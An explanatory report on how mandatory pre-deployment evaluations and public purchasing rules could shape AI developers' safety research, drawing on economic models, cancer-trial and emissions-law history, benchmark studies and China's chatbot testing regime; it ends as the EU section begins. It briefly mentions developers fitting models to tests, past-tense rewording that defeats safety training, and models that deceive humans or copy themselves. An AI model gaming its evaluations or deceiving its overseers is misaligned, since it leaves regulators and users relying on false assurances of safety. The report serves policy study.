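# Required pre-deployment evaluations and public purchasing rules as ways to change what AI developers research

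## What are the two levers, and why might developers do too little safety research without them?

Governments have two broad ways to push AI developers towards safety research. They can forbid developers to deploy a new model until someone has tested it to a set standard, or they can buy AI only from developers whose models passed such tests before release. Both rest on the claim that market pressure alone gives developers too little reason to find out how dangerous their models are or to make them safer.

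The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model handles a wide variety of tasks, and other companies build their own products on top of it. Laws often identify frontier models by the amount of computing power, or compute, used to train them. This measure is convenient but incomplete. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by a large international group of experts, points out that developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it works on an answer, which a threshold on training compute does not capture.

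Deployment means putting a model to use. It is external when customers or the public get the model and internal when only the developer uses it, for instance to write code for its next model. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so a rule that covers only external deployment leaves out some of the strongest models.

A pre-deployment evaluation is a structured test that takes place before either kind of use. Evaluations differ in what they measure:

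- **Capability**, or what a model can do. In 2025 several developers tested whether their new models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They could not rule it out, and released the models with additional safeguards.
- **Behaviour**, or how a model tends to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, then counted their errors. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to endorse a conspiracy theory, give unsafe medical advice or make similar mistakes.
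- **Safeguards**, or how well the protections around a model hold when someone tries to get past them. Researchers have shown that rewording a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to defeat a model's safety training.

### "Not until tested" and "not from you unless tested"

An evaluation mandate is a legal duty to have a model evaluated before deployment. Some mandates include a blocking power, which lets an authority forbid, delay or suspend the deployment. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, proposes a mandate with this power in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research where it could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that presented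 unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Twenty organisations asked the US Senate for mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment in a September 2026 letter, published on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

A mandate can also be narrower. A regulator might leave a model's general release unrestricted but forbid its use in hospitals or power stations until it has passed tests for that setting.

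A purchasing requirement is a condition that a supplier or product must meet to win or keep a public contract. Its strict form is an eligibility condition, which rules out any bidder who misses it, and its mild form is a scoring advantage, which gives extra credit for something optional. Unlike a mandate, a purchasing requirement lets a developer refuse the tests, give up the government's business and go on selling to everyone else, so the pressure depends on how much the developer wants that business.

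Most public purchases follow roughly the same steps. An agency decides what it needs and publishes a call for bids, which lists the conditions every bidder must meet and the criteria for comparing offers. Suppliers bid by a deadline. Officials reject bids that fail an eligibility condition, score the rest on price and quality, and pick a winner. The agency and the winner then sign a contract, which may require the supplier to keep meeting the conditions while the contract runs. It may also include a flow-down, a term that the main contractor must pass on to its own suppliers. Flow-downs matter for AI because an agency that buys a chatbot or a coding tool from one company may be getting a frontier model from another. Agencies can also order from a standing contract that a central purchasing office has already negotiated, where a safety condition has little effect unless the office wrote it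 into that contract.

### Why a developer may spend too little

Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who neither made nor bought it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who never consented to them. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer doesn't pay for. An attacker who uses a model to disable a hospital's computers also harms third parties, on a larger scale. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will spend much less on preventing such harm than would be best for society. The gap widens when harm is spread across many people, slow to appear or hard to trace to its source.

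Buyers cannot see how safe a model is. They can try out its writing or code in an afternoon, but only the developer knows what data went into it, what went wrong during training and how it did on internal tests. Outsiders cannot easily check by building a copy, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic, a developer itself, calls for developers to narrow "the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". If customers cannot tell a careful developer's model from a careless one's, the careful developer cannot charge more for it and has trouble earning back the money it spent on safety.

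AI developers know more about their models than buyers do, but even developers cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a given harmful behaviour. Some of what buyers want to know is therefore unknown to anyone, and finding it out takes research.

Competition between developers can also discourage testing. Suppose two companies have models of similar quality, and one delays its release by two months for further tests. The other sells in the meantime, and some of the customers it wins will stay with it. Both companies might prefer that both test, but neither can bring that about by testing alone. A mandate that binds both removes the disadvantage of testing first, while a purchasing requirement removes it only for sales to government.

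Developers say much of this themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter on the danger of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", though it also allows that safety may be somewhat profitable if the market or the fear of regulation demands it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". The commentator Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with that sentence but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A company in the lead may have its own reasons to want a slower race, so Amodei's admission is weaker evidence than it seems.

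Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions. Investors putting in that much money will expect better models soon, which puts pressure on developers. Governments feel similar pressure, since they may fear that slowing their own developers would let other countries get ahead.

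### What the market already rewards

Developers already do a fair amount of safety research, most of it without being forced to. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and asked what a company stood to gain from each kind of work. Apart from compliance with present or future regulation, they found two motives. A reputation for safety helps attract staff and customers, and some safety research improves the product. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots far more helpful. Work on better human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, more than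 any other topic.

Business customers also create demand for safer models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve travellers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a safer model or do extra safety training itself. In Tsoy's economic model, competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that supplies the underlying AI model may still invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of an improvement that benefits all its customers.

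Victims can also already sue under ordinary law, and Mills reports that President Trump and others say civil or criminal liability will keep companies careful. Amodei's own answer to the race to the bottom is a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety because Anthropic has shown that a careful company can also succeed commercially.

These incentives are real and may be enough for everyday failures, since a company whose chatbot insults customers loses them. The reply is much less convincing for harms that are rare, very large and fall on strangers, which are the harms that most proposals for mandates are meant to prevent. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks altogether. Reputation works when a failure is visible and publicly linked to a company, and a disaster that has never happened has not yet driven away any customers. Liability requires a court to trace the harm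 to somebody's choices, but responsibility for an AI system is spread over the developer, the company that built the application, the organisation that deployed it and the user. A company also cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of damages stops growing beyond a certain size of disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, on the view that insurers would insist on minimum precautions and are not racing rivals to launch products.

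Liability can even discourage research. Delaney and colleagues discuss "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers build to show deception or another dangerous trait so that they can study it. A company that does this work creates a record that it knew how its products might go wrong, which may make a court more likely to find it negligent. Only one of the 80 papers was about model organisms. None was mainly about the risks of interactions between different developers' AI systems, where blame is hard to assign.

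Those counts are more than two years old and leave out unpublished research, so they are a poor guide to what developers study now. Delaney and colleagues also set aside the convictions of the companies' staff, which may well produce more safety research than incentives alone would. Anthropic researchers, for example, pioneered the work on model organisms. But the reasoning about motives does not depend on the counts. The market rewards research that improves a product or prevents embarrassment, and any other research depends on the convictions of staff.

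### Amount, subject and use

"More safety research" can mean several things, and a lever that changes one of them may leave the others alone.

One aim could be a larger amount of safety research, but good figures on the current amount are scarce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives one company's estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not measure total effort. The estimate also covers only one week at a company that markets itself on safety, so it may not be typical. No one has established the right share, so it is hard to call 6% too low on its own. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) discusses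 a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a minimum share of compute for safety research. Such a minimum would need a definition of safety research, but there is no clear boundary between work that makes a model safer and work that makes it more capable. A developer under pressure to show more safety research could therefore relabel some of its existing work.

A lever can also change what developers research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly studied alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) and pre-release testing, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as biased answers. Requiring pre-deployment tests might well strengthen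 this trend, even if the total amount of research grew.

A lever can also change whether anyone acts on test results. A developer may test a model well, find something alarming and still release it on schedule. Many companies have promised not to do this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes company policies that set capability thresholds, commit the developer to test whether a model is approaching them, and prescribe stronger security and deployment safeguards if it is. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025. A few jurisdictions had begun to write some of these practices into law by February 2026, but most remained voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk was acceptable. Amodei (2026),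 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends in part on the developer being "willing (or required)" to withhold it at signs of trouble. A power to block release would allow withholding to be required, which could matter a great deal even if the power led to no additional research.

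## How does a required evaluation change what developers research?

A required evaluation changes what developers research by changing how much that research is worth to them, even if the law doesn't mention research. Work on a danger that customers cannot see may earn nothing in the market. But if a developer has to pass a test for that danger before it can sell, the same work can let it start selling sooner.

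### The arithmetic of failing

A required evaluation can give a developer a financial reason to fund safety research. Suppose a developer has a model that will earn $100m a month, but the law requires the model to pass a test before release. If the model fails, the developer needs three months to fix it and pass on the second try, so failing costs $300m. The model currently has a 60% chance of passing, so the expected loss is 40% of $300m, or $120m. A $50m safety research programme would raise the chance of passing to 90% and cut the expected loss to $30m. The developer would therefore spend $50m to save $90m. Without the test, the same programme would cost $50m and save nothing.

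Now suppose that engineers can get the same rise for $10m by training the model on questions much like those in the test. The model then does well on such questions and behaves everywhere else as it did before. The developer compares its options (all the figures are invented):

| What the developer does | Spending | Chance of passing | Expected cost of delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 60% | $120m | $120m |
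| Safety research | $50m | 90% | $30m | $80m |
| Fits the model to the test | $10m | 90% | $30m | $40m |
| Both, if together they make passing certain | $60m | 100% | $0 | $60m |

Fitting the model to the test is the cheapest option, and it also removes the developer's reason to do the research. Once the model has a 90% chance of passing, further work can save at most the remaining $30m in expected losses, so a $50m research programme costs more than it could save.

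A developer may choose research even if the test can be gamed. If fitting raised the chance of passing to only 70%, its total cost would be $100m, so the developer would choose research at $80m. The two options cost the same when fitting gives about a 77% chance of passing. The test may also fail safe models or pass dangerous ones, which weakens the link between research and passing.

The penalty also has to be large enough. With a delay of one month instead of three, the research would save only $30m, less than the $50m it costs, so the developer would not do it. The incentive also depends on how likely the developer already is to pass. A developer that is 95% sure of passing can save at most $15m, and one whose model is very unlikely to pass may find that spending $50m hardly improves its chances. Developers between these extremes have the most to gain from research. A purchasing requirement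 creates a similar incentive, except that the developer risks losing a contract instead of being delayed.

### Going beyond the pass mark

A fixed pass mark rewards a developer for reaching it but not for exceeding it. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) prove this for a simple case in which each developer knows exactly how much it must spend to reach the mark. If it spends less, it cannot deploy and loses the money. If it spends at least that much, it gets the full value of deployment, and any extra spending adds nothing. Every developer that submits a model therefore meets the mark exactly, and a developer whose model is worth less than the cost of reaching the mark doesn't submit one.

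Real developers have some reason to aim higher than the pass mark, because they cannot be sure they will pass. In the example above, each extra percentage point on the chance of passing is worth $3m. But the extra margin only protects against failing, so a developer that is certain to pass has no use for it.

To give developers a reason to go further, Bornstein and colleagues add a contest on top of the pass mark. It runs as follows:

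1. The regulator announces the mark, a deadline and an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, then submits the model. It cannot get this money back, which makes the contest an "all-pay auction", in which losers pay their bids as well as winners.
3. The regulator rejects every model below the mark and clears the rest for deployment.
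4. It pairs the cleared models at random, and the more compliant model in each pair earns the extra reward.

How much a developer should spend depends on how much it wants the reward and how much its competitors want it. Let *p* be the cost of reaching the mark, *v* the value of the reward to this developer, and *F(v)* the share of competitors that value the reward at *v* or less. The best amount to spend is

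*p + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz*

The middle term is the reward multiplied by the chance of winning it. The last term is the part of that expected reward the developer keeps as profit. If competitors' valuations were spread evenly between zero and $100m, a developer that valued the reward at $60m would have a 60% chance of winning and an expected reward of $36m, so it would have reason to spend $18m beyond the cost of meeting the mark. A developer that valued it at $20m would spend only $2m extra. Every developer exceeds the mark, but most of the extra effort comes from those that value the reward most.

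In calculations by Bornstein and colleagues for two assumed distributions of valuations, spending on compliance was roughly 20% higher than under a plain pass mark, and participation was roughly 15% higher. The gain in participation disappeared where compliance was very cheap or very expensive. Because the developers were imaginary, these results show that the idea is coherent but give little evidence of how large the effect would be in practice.

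A regulator may be able to offer a valuable prize without paying cash. IFP, an American think tank, reports that vouchers which shorten the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a drug by four to six months routinely sell for over $100m. Faster review of an AI model could also be worth a great deal.

The weak point is the score, because the proof assumes that a higher score always costs more to reach and that the developer's test data resemble the regulator's. To support the first assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on sets of faces in which the minority group made up between 5% and 50% of the data. A measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.55 to 9.38 as the share rose, so in this case fairness did require extra data. But they leave how to stop developers from getting round the evaluation to future work. If a developer can raise its score by fitting the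 model to the test, a contest for the highest score gives it more reason to do so, and the prize may go to the developer that does this best.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that setting the pass mark too low can make products less safe than having no rule at all, if the rule applies to the wrong company.

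Their model has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and brings its safety to some level. A specialist then adapts the model for one use, say medicine, and can make it safer. Each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, so each additional step of safety is more expensive than the last. A safer product earns more revenue, which the companies share. In the simplest version, all the constants equal one, so a product with safety of 0.5 earns 0.5.

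Without regulation, and with revenue split equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer then knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever level it starts from. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the specialist has to do all the work at a cost of 0.2401. It still carries on, because its revenue of 0.245 leaves a tiny profit. The developer also collects 0.245, at no cost, which is more than its earlier 0.1875. The product's safety therefore falls to 0.49.

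Safety can fall much further than from 0.50 to 0.49. In the model, with the same equal split, a floor below 0.375 has no effect. Any floor above that gives the developer a reason to stop investing, and one just above it would cut the product's safety by about a quarter. A floor moderately above 0.5 raises safety. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split once they know the rule, safety again falls to 0.49, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue, and the specialist makes no profit. They prove that, as long as each company gets some of the revenue, there is always some weak floor on the specialist alone that lowers safety.

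Floors on both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, with revenue split equally, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A voluntary agreement to do the same would not hold, because once the developer had brought safety to 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75 and keep the savings. The developer would then earn less than it did without an agreement, so it would not make the investment. A rule that binds both companies solves this problem, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

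The model's warning may not apply to every required evaluation. In the model, the developer invests in safety because safer products earn more, and the rule backfires because the developer withdraws that investment. That fits everyday failures, but for rare catastrophes there may not be much investment to withdraw. The backfiring rule also binds only the specialist, much like a mandate that tests a hospital's diagnostic tool but not the underlying AI model. A mandate on the developer of a frontier model is quite different. In a numerical example with one developer and three specialists, a minimum safety standard for the developer alone slightly improved safety in all three uses. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly, so it doesn't account for companies fitting their products to the test.

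### What cancer trials did to cancer research

Medicine has required tests before sale for decades, and their effect on research is large enough to measure. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the United States must first show in clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective, and "effective" usually means that patients live longer. If patients would survive for many years anyway, it takes many years to show that a drug helps them.

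Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, give the example of two prostate cancer trials. The first studied patients whose cancer had spread through the body, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The second studied patients with early, localised cancer, followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A private company paid for the first trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

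To see whether this was a general pattern, Budish and colleagues matched the institute's register of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. They sorted the trials and the records by type of cancer and how far it had spread, which gave 201 groups of patients. About 70% of patients with localised cancers survived for five years, and some 6,000 trials were open to them. About 10% of patients with metastatic cancers, which have spread to distant parts of the body, survived that long, and nearly 12,000 trials were open to them. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Adjusting roughly for the years of life lost to each stage changed these differences little.

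These counts alone do not show that the trial requirement was responsible, because scientists might have fewer promising ideas for early cancers. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at cancers, mainly of the blood, for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for survival and can be observed sooner. Trials for the less deadly leukaemias and lymphomas do not necessarily take longer than trials for the deadlier ones, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. If a shortage of ideas were the cause, the less deadly blood cancers should also have attracted less research, but Budish and colleagues found no negative relation between survival and research in this group.

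Both public and private money went less often to trials for patients with long survival, but the tendency was significantly stronger for private money. All six drugs or other technologies that regulators had approved for preventing cancer had relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

*What inventions are we missing?* (Williams, 2019) gives an estimate of 890,000 lost years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, worth $89 billion. Survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, with a gap of 1.07 years of life per patient. The estimate multiplies this gap by the number of patients and values each lost year at $100,000. It attributes the whole gap to the difference in trial length, which is a strong assumption, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figure.

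The data also have problems. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* objects that the institute's register is a non-random subset of all cancer trials. Budish and colleagues knew the sponsors of only about half of the trials, and about three quarters of those reported public funding, so the register is a poor guide to how much cancer research is private. These problems would undermine the main finding only if private trials were missing more often for patients with long survival, which is possible but not obvious.

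The effect of a required trial also depends on other conditions. Budish and colleagues give two reasons why a long wait deters companies. Managers may care too much about the near future, and a patent usually starts to run when a company invents a drug, so years of testing use up years of protected sales. AI developers don't face this patent limit, but competitors may overtake a model within months, so waiting similarly shortens the time a developer has to profit from it.

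The cancer evidence suggests that, for AI, the time and money needed to demonstrate safety can influence what developers research as much as how high the pass mark is. A drug company can choose to work on diseases with short trials. A developer of general-purpose models has less choice of product, but it can choose which safety problems to work on. If developers can satisfy a mandate with evidence from a two-week test, methods whose benefit shows up within two weeks will become more valuable to them, but methods that prevent harm over a year of use may not.

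Surrogate endpoints give results sooner but can reward the wrong thing. IFP describes how the drug bevacizumab was approved for breast cancer based on a surrogate endpoint, then lost that approval when later studies found no effect on survival. A quick AI test that stands in for real-world safety carries the same risk.

### Standards that nobody could yet meet

In cancer drug trials, companies must prove what a product already does. A government can also set a standard that no existing product meets and leave industry to find a way to meet it. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) uses the term "technology forcing" for this strategy. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90% by 1975 (IPWatchdog, *Evolution of Auto Exhaust Catalysts*, 2017). Equitable Growth (2016) notes that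 the technology to meet these standards did not exist when the Act passed, and that the Act did not prescribe a particular technology. Companies could develop their own device or license someone else's.

The engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, which turns harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones, by the late 1950s. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, carmakers did not adopt it. The government accused them of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market, and the case ended in a settlement. They worked seriously on a converter fit for mass production only after the 1970 Act. Before then, they lacked a reason to spend money on the problem, because a driver who bought a cleaner car got almost none of the benefit of the cleaner air.

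Carmakers said the standard was impossible. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes a vice president of General Motors, who told Congress in 1972 that requiring converters on all 1975 models could conceivably bring a "complete stoppage of the entire production". The companies were right that the original dates were very tight, since the government postponed the deadlines and Congress revised the timetable in 1977. But the industry survived, and converters became standard equipment. According to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, though later and stricter limits contributed to that improvement. Much of the core technology came from catalyst manufacturers, which suggests that a standard for AI developers could also create business for outside companies that sell safety methods.

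Setting a standard beyond what current technology can meet deals with part of the pass-mark problem, because a developer can't settle for a mark it hasn't yet reached. But companies must believe the government will enforce the standard. If they expect it to give way, they may put their effort into arguing for delay. Gerard and Lave compared the emission rules with car safety rules of the same period and concluded that how regulators implement such a standard strongly affects which technologies companies develop and adopt.

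The comparison with AI fails mainly on measurement. In 1970 people could measure carbon monoxide, even though nobody knew how to build a car that met the emissions limit. A law could likewise require that an AI model never help anyone build a biological weapon, and developers might well find new ways to prevent it. But before they could pass, somebody would have to devise a measurement as trustworthy as an exhaust test.

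### What existing AI safety tests reward

Many of the tests AI researchers have used to measure safety would have been poor candidates for a required evaluation. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) labeled "safety" measure anything different from general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

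Ren and colleagues first tested a group of models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logical reasoning. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the others, so the researchers could use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine each model's results into a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models. The researchers then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated how closely that ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the models rank in the same order on safety as on capability, and −100% means the order is reversed. They treated anything under 40% as low.

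| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
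| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests that are phrased to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help to build biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. If a law set a pass mark on TruthfulQA, a developer could reach it just by training the larger model it already planned to train. This would cost even less than fitting the model to the test, since the developer would spend nothing extra, and the mandate would add no safety research.

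A required test changes research most when ordinary progress doesn't help a developer pass it. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, so if these were required, a developer that made no special effort would move further from the pass mark with each generation. It would have to keep finding new ways to remove dangerous knowledge or to stop its models from flattering users.

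Small choices in scoring can determine whether a regulator's test measures calibration or mostly accuracy. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across the chat models, because it combines calibration with accuracy. Another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. If a regulator used the Brier score, a developer could improve its result simply by making its models more accurate.

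The study has limits that matter for policy. A benchmark with a low correlation measures something other than capability, but it may still measure safety poorly. The figure of "around half" depends on which benchmarks were included, and one of them, GPQA, is a very hard science exam that its creators offered for experiments on supervising models, not as a safety score. The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness tests once measured something distinct from capability but later came to follow it, so a regulator would need to recheck its tests as models improve.

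A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. Researchers can remove the effect of capability by testing the same model before and after applying a safety method. Ren and colleagues consider this weak as an informal norm because researchers and companies can easily ignore it. They report, for instance, that Google DeepMind used part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although its creators had included that part only for comparison. A law would be stronger because it could require the before-and-after test.

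All this concerns what tests would reward. There is little direct evidence on whether required or expected tests have changed what AI laboratories research. Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks and did not observe how companies chose their projects. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies had turned towards alignment and pre-release testing, as one would expect if they were preparing for mandatory tests. But the companies also had commercial reasons to do this work, and a count of papers cannot show which motive explains the change.

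A better study would compare research before and after a rule took effect, and between developers above and below its threshold. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (2007) offers a model from car regulation. It used patent applications for emission controls to track how carmakers responded to standards enacted between 1970 and 1998. AI safety research is harder to count. Records of each project's staff time and computing power would be more informative than papers, but developers hold those records.

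## Which governments already require evaluation before deployment?

China, unlike the European Union and the United States, requires a company to satisfy officials before it offers the public a general-purpose chatbot. The EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but leaves the release decision to them. California makes large developers publish their own safety rules and follow them, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. The US federal government tests models before release only if the developer agrees. Rules for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, can be much stricter than the American and European rules for general-purpose models. This was the position in early December 2026, and several important duties start only in 2027 or 2028.

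### China: officials test the chatbot

China's basic rules for generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws), took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. A company's internal model is therefore exempt even if it is far more capable than a public chatbot that the rules cover.

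Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Officials generally apply that phrase to all public-facing generative AI, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

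A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, describes how to carry out the assessment. An English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", a group that includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system but also the promotion of violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include disclosing trade secrets, invading privacy and, in sensitive fields such as medical information, giving answers that are badly wrong. The company tests its model for these risks as follows:

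1. It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others.
2. It puts at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model and has people check the answers. It also checks answers to at least 1,000 questions with automated tools. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
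3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that the model should answer even though they touch on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, ethnicity or gender.
4. It tries at least 300 questions from each of these two sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

A model could give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The two refusal thresholds are better designed, because a model that refused everything would meet the first but fail the second.

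A company can still easily fit its model to the test, because it writes the questions itself and the standard lists training against a bank of risky questions as an acceptable way to make a model safer. The company must refresh its questions at least once a month and reassess the model after important updates, but this helps only if the new questions differ much from the old ones. The test also doesn't check whether people can get around a model's safeguards. Bit Wise points out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 draft relied on simple questions and answers and didn't require deliberate attempts to trick the model. The final version measures a model's answers in much the same way.

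The standard also covers training data. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source. People must then check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable. These rules affect how a company builds its model, so it cannot meet them just by adjusting the model's answers at the end.

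The standard is formally a recommendation, and CSET questions how enforceable its stricter parts are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models. But a company that passes its own tests must still create test accounts for the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, so that officials or their contractors can question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. The questions cover political topics and President Xi Jinping, according to Euronews (2024), which cites a Financial Times report. An employee of a company in Hangzhou said the tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

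Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that lawyers have observed many companies merely registering their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise compares the two views, and its interviews mostly support Sheehan. The older filing for algorithms was largely a formality, but the newer one for generative AI involved repeated testing, and officials could keep a product offline. The Chinese company NetEase, which sells compliance services, reported that provincial offices often demanded better scores than the draft standard required. It advised clients to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to aim for a refusal rate of at least 97%.

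The interviews took place from April to June 2024, when procedures were changing quickly, so details may be out of date. The two filings still existed in 2026, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*: one with the central CAC for the algorithm and another with the provincial office for the generative AI service.

China's filing system has grown quickly. Companies had completed filings for 190 models by August 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in the previous two months. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration for products that directly use an already filed model. Apps that are already online must display their model's name and filing number. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store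 Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple has added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China. The app store may therefore become another checkpoint.

These totals include only models that passed. Nobody outside the process knows how many models officials delayed, or how much companies changed their models to get through. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can always try again. The option to retry does little to weaken a company's incentive to pass, since every additional round of testing delays its sales.

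China's mandatory evaluation can therefore block a launch, but it mainly gives companies a reason to study how to control a model's output. An earlier technical document told developers to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive humans, copy themselves or help create biological weapons, though it gave no details. The 2024 draft dropped that passage, and the final list of 31 risks includes none of these dangers. China's experience is good evidence that a government can check more than a thousand AI services before launch, but much weaker evidence about tests for catastrophic risks, which are harder to measure than forbidden answers.

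### The European Union: developers must evaluate, and then they decide

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses of AI.

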